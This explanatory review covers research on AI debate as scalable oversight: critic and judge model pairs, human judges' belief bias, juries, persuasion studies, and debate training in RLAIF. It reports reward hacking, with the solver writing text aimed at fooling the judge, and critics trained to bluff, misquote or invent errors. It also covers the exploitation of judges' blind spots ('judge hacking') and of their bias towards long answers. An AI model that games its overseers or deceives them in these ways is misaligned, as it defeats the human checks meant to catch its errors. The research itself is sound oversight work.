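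Most of debate's benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 45 puzzles wrong, and the judge accepted 22 of those solutions after consultancy and 10 after debate, while rejecting hardly any right ones in either case. Wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all solutions for the larger Qwen pair, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for the Opus pair. The share of right solutions that judges rejected stayed roughly the same or fell, so the critic was not simply making judges more negative.

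Letting the judge hear more from the proposer's side didn't have this effect. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen judge two independent consultants instead of one, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and with the smaller Qwen pair it fell by nearly 6 points.

### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims, for example by tracing the program on a particular input, rather than just summarise them.

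The table below compares the five pairs. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus the macro-F1 of a judge that sees only the solution, calculated from Elasky and colleagues' error counts. The other columns show how often the judge did some of its own checking before a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Critic's lead | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 19 points | 99% | 98% |
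| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 18 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 12 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | −6 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 1 point | 67% | 53% |

The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two pairs where debate made no difference. That advantage therefore doesn't explain when a critic helps.

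In one successful exchange, the programming problem was to build a tree with a given number of nodes, $n$, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n - 1$, but the program being judged rejected only totals below $n$, so with three nodes it tried to reach totals of 3 and 4, which are impossible. Without a critic, the judge found that the program worked on the examples in the problem statement and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the error, the judge made up a new test case, worked through it and rejected the program.

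The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right answer was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly listed a special rule for 0 in the program, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The figures for checking come from a single model, Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and filled in a questionnaire about each one. No person reviewed its labels, and it may have misjudged what counts as checking. But a fall from 82% to 31% within one pair is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

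A more serious doubt is whether the successful judges used the critic's arguments or just copied its verdict. Their macro-F1 after debate was within three points of the critic's in all three pairs, which is what copying would produce. The team's June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports figures on this for three pairs. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues now say that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to check both sides.

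Those two descriptions of the judge are hard to reconcile. A judge can check superficially and still let the critic decide what to look at, and questions that mislead a strong critic are likely to be hard for a weaker judge too. In either case, the method depends on the critic being right. That is good enough for catching honest mistakes, but it would be far less reassuring if the critic had a reason to mislead. No critic in these experiments had such a reason.

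### The judge's strength and its instructions

Elasky and colleagues also kept the larger Qwen pair's debates unchanged and varied only the judge. Replacing the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had done the debating reduced the gain over consultancy to about a quarter. Simplifying the judge's instructions, which had told it to distrust the proposer and find its own counterexamples, also reduced the gain.

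| Judge | Gain with original instructions | Gain with simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Scores in debate hardly changed, with a macro-F1 between 0.833 and 0.847 in all four cases. The gain shrank because judges did better in consultancy. The original instructions had encouraged the smaller judge to invent faults in correct programs when it had no critic to go by, so about half of the 14-point gain came from instructions that lowered its consultancy score. The 7.3-point gain is the better estimate of what a critic adds for that judge. The simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, however, partly because it more often failed to write its verdict in the required form.

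### The rebuttals added nothing

Since the 2018 proposal, the theory of debate has relied on debaters answering each other until the dispute is small enough to settle. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three successful pairs, macro-F1 was 0.846, 0.896 and 0.761 without rebuttals and 0.833, 0.906 and 0.773 with them. None of these differences is significant, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of solutions.

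In earlier experiments, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports equal accuracy after one round and two. Someone who only wants a grade for each answer can save money by skipping the rebuttals. On the puzzles, a critic's opening and the Opus judge's verdict together cost about $0.76 per task, compared with about $1.55 for a full debate.

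These results are only weak evidence about the theoretical protocols, though. In the payments example, Bob's first objection doesn't settle the dispute, because Alice can deny it, and the judge needs all ten steps to reach a payment that can be looked up. By contrast, one well-chosen input can expose a faulty program straight away. Tasks that a single objection can settle can't show how further rounds help. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters to use the extra rounds, and the self-play experiment, which did use trained debaters, compared one round with only two. Rebuttals might also matter more during training than when a judge only grades answers.

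### How far five pairs can go

The two conditions are a hypothesis, as Elasky and colleagues say, because the experiment included only five pairs. A measure unrelated to the usefulness of debate would have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The type of task may also have played a part, since both puzzle pairs succeeded but only one of the three code pairs did. The results for the unsuccessful pairs don't rule out a small benefit, because the experiment couldn't reliably detect gains smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

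The debater and judge also came from the same family of models in every pair. A reader of the June update pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. A judge may interpret a related model's arguments more accurately, but it may also miss the same errors. Testing a judge from another family would help separate the two effects.

The choice of tasks also matters. Elasky and colleagues had good reason to drop BigCodeBench, a widely used set of Python problems, but doing so means that the positive results come from tasks with unusually clear answers. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, debate made judges much worse at rejecting solutions that failed the tests. Judges accepted 90% of these solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous problem descriptions, and their review flagged 646 of the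 1,140 problems. One test, for example, expected a series running from 1 to 10 January inclusive to have nine entries, so debaters who correctly argued for ten were marked wrong.

### Mathematics, and a minimum level of ability

The June update adds competition mathematics for three of the pairs and a simpler explanation of the results, that debate helps once the judge is above a minimum level of ability. This minimum seems to depend on the subject, because debate helped gpt-oss in mathematics but not in code. According to the update's summary, debate helped in five of eight cases and had no effect in "the other two", but the results show three cases without a clear benefit.

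The update also reports results for a judge who sees the solution but no argument about it, and the mathematics results look much weaker by comparison.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy in every row, but judges did worse with consultancy than with no argument at all. A proposer defending its own solution persuaded judges to accept wrong answers, and adding a critic mostly corrected this. Only the larger Qwen pair beat a judge that saw just the solution, by about 5 points. The smaller Qwen judge did better without either debate or consultancy. But on code and puzzles, the three successful pairs beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points, which is much better evidence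 that the critic gave the judge useful information.

A commenter with experience of earlier debate research objected to macro-F1 because it favours judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, while one that accepts at random 90% of the time scores 0.40, though neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Since consultancy makes judges agree too often, part of debate's advantage could come from the choice of metric.

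Elasky and colleagues answered this objection by calculating that, for the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would differ by about 1 point, far less than the measured 14. Plain accuracy also rose in the successful code and puzzle pairs, by 7.6 points for Qwen, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. That settles most of the objection for those pairs. In mathematics, however, the larger Qwen pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy, so the macro-F1 figure alone would exaggerate how many verdicts debate had corrected.

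The same commenter thought the procedure sounded more like an elaborate grader than a debate, since the critic is free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. Their experiments test whether a second opinion from a strong model helps a weak judge, and on the right pairs it clearly does. They don't test the 2018 proposal's central idea, that competition will make a debater tell the truth when it otherwise wouldn't.

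### When the gap in ability widens

In these experiments, debate helped judges within a certain range of ability. Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B were too weak to make good use of it, while judges as strong as the debaters gained little or even lost accuracy. The lower end of that range matters most, because scalable oversight is meant for supervisors who fall further behind the models they supervise.

*Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the widening gap using four games in which one model oversees another: debate, the party game Mafia, finding deliberately planted flaws in code, and war games. It expresses the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. On the usual scale, a player 100 points behind should win 36% of games, one 200 points behind 24%, and one 400 points behind 9%. These percentages only show what a gap means in an ordinary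 contest and are not the success rates of oversight.

Engels and colleagues were interested in nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in strength between supervisor and supervised system, but that success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger. Smaller gaps make each stage safer but require more stages. If each of five stages succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only 59% of the time.

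The size of the gap between judge and debater can mislead, however, as a guide to whether debate will help. The Gemini 3 Flash judge solved 12.5% of the puzzles and its debater 62.5%, the widest gap among the five pairs, but debate helped it a great deal. The gpt-oss judge was only about 9 points behind its debater and gained nothing. Checking a proposed rule against example grids is far easier than finding the rule, so a judge that is very poor at solving a puzzle can still follow an argument about it. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing, before relying on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the arguments it is given. A developer can run that test only on questions with known answers, and would have to repeat it each time the debaters improved.

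## Human judges and their prior beliefs

Judges who read a debate about an invented story have no prior opinion on the answer, but a person supervising an AI system often will, and that opinion may be wrong. The main concern about human judges in the 2018 proposal was belief bias, and two research teams have since studied it by recording what people believed before and after a debate.

### A hundred pairs of statements

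For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments such as mirror molecules, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general claims, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same topic and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then gave up because they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will find the false statement more plausible.

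Next, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters did not know what the participant believed. Finally, the participant answered the specific question again. In the consultancy version, the participant could also ask the consultant questions.

The analysis covers 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by models. About half the people held the false general belief, partly because Carro and colleagues removed participants at random when one group was too large. The starting scores therefore don't represent the public.

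| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests), although neither half of the sample shows a significant gain on its own. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. If unsure people had guessed again at random, accuracy would still have risen a little, because it started at 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the 23 switches would then have split about 13 to 10, so random guessing does not explain the whole gain.

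The final score is less impressive, since guessing could easily produce 53 right answers out of 92. In two of the other experiments, people also read one of the same debates and answered again before discussing it. Accuracy rose by 11.0 points among 127 people in one experiment and by 3.8 points among 105 in the other. Across all 324 people in the three experiments, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but it is much less likely to be due to chance, and the combined final score is clearly better than guessing.

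Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% while their accuracy fell slightly, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 points to about 25. In debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, but accuracy rose more, so overconfidence shrank from 17 points to 10. The final accuracy scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.75% for consultancy, are too close in samples this small to prove that debate leaves people more accurate. The difference between the changes in accuracy, a rise of 16 points in debate and a fall of 2.5 in consultancy, is harder to attribute to chance.

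Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 other people read a debate about one statement and then answer a question about a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question afterwards. Tested against chance and corrected for the number of tests, the second figure had a p-value of 1.0, the highest possible. Their case for transfer is that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% accuracy among people who answered the question under debate. With so few people, though, the true difference could be as much as 15 points one way or 13 the other, so transfer may be real but this experiment doesn't establish it.

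Another weakness is that Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and no expert in the fields checked them. The "false" statement about supersonic research is close to the truth, because the US government paid for the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the funding in 1971.

### Do models really fail to correct themselves?

The paper's title contrasts people with "weaker AI models". These models are weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, but they had far more knowledge relevant to these questions than the people did. The table shows how well five commercial models judged when they used their own knowledge and when the prompt gave them a false general belief.

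| Judge | Own knowledge, before → after | False belief in the prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

When the models used their own knowledge, only GPT-5.2's accuracy changed significantly, and it improved (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell, but the decline was just short of significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .068). Even after that decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people were after a debate.

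Comparing gains in points favours the people, because a judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points. The share of errors each judge corrected is a fairer comparison. People corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers, or 35%, and GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of 30, or 43%. GPT-5.2 also gave up 2 of its 168 right answers, while people gave up 4 of 38. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers and gave up 17 of its 162 right ones. On this measure, the paper's title fits Claude Sonnet 4 but not GPT-5.2.

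Carro and colleagues put false beliefs in the prompt because the models would otherwise have had few errors to correct. They told the judge to answer from the assigned belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, but allowed it to revise the belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. GPT-5.2 initially chose the right statement in 33 of 198 cases despite the assigned belief, then abandoned 28 of those answers after the debate. It hardly ever abandoned right answers when it used its own knowledge, so it was probably following the instruction more closely after the debate. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may seem contradictory. Unlike a person who is simply mistaken, the judge was told what to believe, so these results are a poor guide to how a model would treat a false belief of its own.

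Two of the models improved in this condition. GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly 10, averaged over true and false assigned beliefs. Both gains were statistically significant. The word "mixed", which Carro and colleagues use in their abstract, describes the results better than the "do not" in their title.

Three small open models were less accurate after debate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Their accuracy also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A developer who always presented the arguments in the same order could easily miss this.

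### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people's beliefs are weak, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, about which many people have strong beliefs. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o with reference sources argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

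| Judges | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The differences are unequal because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and, if anything, made sceptics more accurate. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, it changed the judge's mind about half the time. The abstract calls both differences improvements, which makes debate look much more useful to mainstream judges than to sceptics.

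The two groups started almost level, so a judge's general view of the pandemic was little help in predicting which claims that judge would get wrong. The study is therefore a weaker test of false beliefs than Carro and colleagues' study, in which the two groups started 42 points apart. It is stronger evidence that debate works on an emotionally charged subject, at least when both sides can cite sources.

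Debate also left judges better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who states 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did and only slightly worse than the debate judges did. The debate judges would have scored about 0.21 by stating 70% every time.

Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the human judges, giving it their demographic details and their beliefs about COVID-19. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had been told which person it was playing, compared with 69.8% when it had no role and 70.1% for the people themselves. So an assigned belief did not stop GPT-4o from using its own knowledge, whereas the prompts in the other experiment told the models not to use theirs. Results for models that play biased people therefore depend heavily on how the role is worded.

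### Blind spots and juries

Neither team's debaters searched for a judge's weaknesses. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters could steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that systematic errors would then make debate exploitable.

Suppose a judge gets 95% of simple statements right. If the errors are random, a liar whose case depends on one simple statement wins 5% of the time. But if the judge always errs on the same 5% of statements, such as those about conditional probability, a liar who can reduce every dispute to one of them wins every time. The honest debater may try to move the dispute elsewhere, but in protocols like the one for adding up payments, the liar decides where to put the false step. The judge's average accuracy is 95% in both cases, so a developer who measured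 only the average would not be able to distinguish them.

As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes having juries of people oversee debates, but this helps only when jurors tend to make different mistakes. If 40% of people have a certain blind spot, a liar who exploits it will fool a single judge 40% of the time, the majority of a three-person jury 35% of the time and the majority of a seven-person jury 29% of the time. If 60% of people have it, the figures are 60%, 65% and 71%, so a larger jury is easier to fool. A diverse jury is supposed to ensure that only a minority of its members have any particular blind spot. In a paper that Carro and colleagues discuss, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call the exploitation of such errors "judge hacking". They stress that a jury has to be reliable even on the worst claim a debater could steer it to, a much stricter standard than being right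 on average.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested juries by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the juror's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains are significant (p = .028), and 65.3% is the highest final score in the human experiments. Weighting the votes made very little difference, giving only two more right verdicts than plain voting both before the debate (33 against 31) and after it (47 against 45).

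The jurors' beliefs mattered far more. With plain voting, juries were right 83% of the time after the debate when most members held the true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most held the false one. Discussion did not improve accuracy either. When 127 people discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Juries of models have the same problem with shared errors, and *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much it matters. The variance of the share of jurors who err, which shrinks as individual mistakes cancel out, is

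$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1+(K-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

where $K$ is the number of jurors, $\epsilon$ is each juror's error rate and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With independent errors, seven jurors reduce the variance to a seventh of one juror's. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 57%, and no number of jurors could bring it below half. In *SLMJury*'s tests of models grading answers, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single model 89.55%.

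Carro and colleagues found much the same with juries of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been assigned different beliefs. Voting brought no significant gain, seven jurors were no better than three, and requiring three jurors to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When juries of seven were drawn from five different models, however, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those jurors also played people of different backgrounds, so either kind of diversity could explain the gain. Diverse juries look promising on this evidence, but nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit their blind spots.

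### Persuasion without an opponent

A related worry is that AI may become so persuasive that no judge can resist it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a single persuader tried to move a participant towards a stance on British policy, and the participant rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

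These results don't show that a liar would win a judged debate. The participants heard only one side, and the policy questions had no right answer, so the experiment measured how far people's views moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. In a debate, the same model argues both sides. If the persuasive skill that Hackenburg and colleagues measured helps both sides equally, its effects cancel out, and the verdict depends on whether the truth is easier to defend.

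The persuasive skill of the two sides in a debate might not cancel out exactly. Extra skill helped the honest side more in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but some persuasive techniques may work better for lies, in which case greater skill would make verdicts worse. The findings on persuasion apply much more directly to consultancy, or to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, because nobody argues back.

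Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with 54 for the elite debaters, and it replied almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, it did no better than debaters they had coached (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Length and speed changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered more, but the result gives some support to the 2018 suggestion that short statements leave less room for manipulation. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiments had at most 100 words per turn, so their judges had much less to read at a time. Short turns also make it harder for an honest debater to explain a difficult point.

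The models in all three studies argued from instructions alone, so none of these results covers debaters that have trained on judges' verdicts.

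## Training a model by debate

A debater that only follows instructions finds the judge's weaknesses by accident. Training on the judge's verdicts makes winning arguments more common, including those that win only because the judge is mistaken. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of wrong solutions written in a certain style and 20% of other wrong solutions, and a model uses that style 2% of the time. In a test on finished answers, the judge would accept 21.5% of the wrong ones, so the weakness would be hard to notice. If training rewards accepted answers, the model may end up using that style almost always, and the judge will then accept nearly all its wrong solutions.

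A test on finished answers therefore can't show whether debate would still work after training. It can also miss a benefit, because a critic that trains alongside the solver can learn to criticise answers in the new style as they become more common.

Training also changes the measure of success. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters learned to argue for assigned answers, and the main measure was how often the judge picked the right one. In newer experiments, the model writes its own solution, and the main measure is whether that solution is right. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton of Google DeepMind explain why in a blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer, as in the 2018 proposal. The critic serves to make the reward more accurate, and it may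 even lie as long as the solver's answers improve.

### One model as solver and critic

The main experiment is the one that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe under the same title. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is RL with a model as judge. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, and each round of training works like this:

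1. The solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, reasons privately and then writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
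4. The solver earns $r$, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic earns $1-r$. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of setting the reward. In one, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared the final answer with the known one, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the two versions with a judge, they used the known answers only to measure the results.

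The judge was a weak supervisor for this task. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the model it judged started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

### A small gain that lasted

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checkable answers | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and checkable answers. With the unrounded figures, that is

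$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The percentage makes a gain of two points sound larger than it is. It also depends heavily on the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. Debate would have recovered 57% of the gap if that run had peaked one point lower, and 37% if it had peaked one point higher.

The evidence that debate beat the judge alone is better but still limited, with four runs against three. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

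The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak through many further training steps. A developer without known answers can't tell where the peak is. They would see only the rising reward, and so would probably train the judge-only model well past its best point. Debate's practical advantage could therefore be much larger than two points.

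To see whether the judge was losing its grip, the researchers tracked how well it told right solutions from wrong ones. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the same for wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.40. If the judge later accepts 74 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the share of all solutions it accepts rises from 85% to 98%, but the MCC falls to 0.08. The judge's MCC declined steadily in this way without a critic, but remained stable for much longer with one.

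Debate took longer to reach its peak. Only half of the training examples were used to train the solver, and Kenton and colleagues had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

The 2018 proposal warned that debaters trained by self-play might go through cycles of learning skills and losing them. The researchers checked for this by matching solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycles after that.

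### Instructions gave way to the reward

Without a critic, the solver learned to write passages aimed at the judge instead of at solving the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver did not show the same habits late in training, although it still took mathematical shortcuts. The critic often correctly pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and this convinced the judge. The critic also quibbled over the wording of problems, but this rarely won it a majority of the verdicts.

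Most versions of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, because agreeing with a correct solution earned it almost no reward. A prompt that openly asked for the best case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

The reward also overrode the solver's instructions to mislead. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong final answers, its accuracy started much lower but climbed to about the same peak as before. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The solver's accuracy recovered with or without a critic, though debate again kept the judge more reliable. In a further test with a weaker judge, they told both the solver and the critic to mislead. The solver still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing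 errors and the judge's verdicts got worse.

So the reward made the solver more accurate than its instructions required and the critic less honest. A developer can't fix the critic by asking it to be fair, and would have to change the rules so that they reward fairness.

Kenton and colleagues call their misleading prompts a mild test, since bad behaviour learned in training may be harder to remove than an instruction. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested this in small models. They trained a critic to accept false health claims, even on questions it could answer correctly, and then used RL to reward correct verdicts. After RL with a judge that never overlooked the behaviour, the critic caught about 74% of false health claims and was still improving, while a critic without the initial training caught about 90%. Recovery was slower when the judge overlooked the behaviour more often.

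In a second experiment, two debaters were instructed to give wrong answers on health questions only. Their accuracy on those questions recovered slowly, and more slowly still in longer debates. This was because what they learned on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, not because they had deceived the judge, which usually penalised their attempts. When half the training questions were about health, up from about 14%, accuracy recovered as fast on health questions as on others. This is less alarming than successful deception, but a developer who rarely trained on a sensitive subject might not notice that training on other subjects wasn't carrying over to it.

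### When a rebuttal helps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, to make it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the judge's decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. Accuracy with the weakened judge, given both critique and rebuttal, was almost the same as with the normal judge given a critique alone.

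With the normal judge, a single critique had already preserved the judge's performance, so adding a rebuttal made no difference. Rebuttals also added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests on finished answers, but the researchers warned that this was not evidence about their value in training. The results with the weakened judge show that rebuttals can help in training.

The content of these debates was less encouraging than the scores. The critic often bluffed, misquoted the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with accusations of its own. Still, the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics when it was given both sides. A rebuttal may help mainly by weakening the effect of a false criticism. That is useful, but it is much less than the 2018 idea, in which two debaters narrow a dispute until a person can settle it.

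### Knowing the truth without being believed

The critic's reward stopped improving fairly early. Kenton and colleagues tested whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability by holding the solver fixed and using the known answers to train the critic in two ways. In one, the critic judged each solution itself and earned a reward for being right. In the other, it earned a reward when it led the usual judge to the right verdict, by supporting correct solutions and refuting wrong ones.

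The critic learned to judge solutions well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The two rewards are on different scales, so their curves can't be compared directly, but the first result shows that the critic could tell many right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to provide a clear reward or too resistant to changing its initial answer. Judges in Google DeepMind's 2024 debates on logic puzzles had a similar problem, picking a wrong answer even after the honest debater had identified its flaw.

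The rules may have made the judge's task harder than necessary. A verdict depended only on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right one. When the critic exposed such a step, the judge might have to work out the answer for itself, which debate is supposed to spare a weak judge from doing. Judging the reasoning as well would reduce this problem, but the researchers would then need a way to check whether the whole argument was sound.

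### Limits on the critic

All these results depend on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long texts and soon won on almost every problem, more by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers than by finding errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. They point out that the critic has a natural advantage, because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the solver has to prepare for any attack.

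Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, so these limits may also keep a critic from making a good objection. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the rules restrain it.

Because the researchers knew the correct answers, they could also see that accuracy was collapsing, add a word limit and confirm that it worked. A developer training a model to plan research would see only the judge's verdicts, and might not notice that the critic had come to dominate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. That would give some warning, although the stronger judge could miss the same errors as the weaker one.

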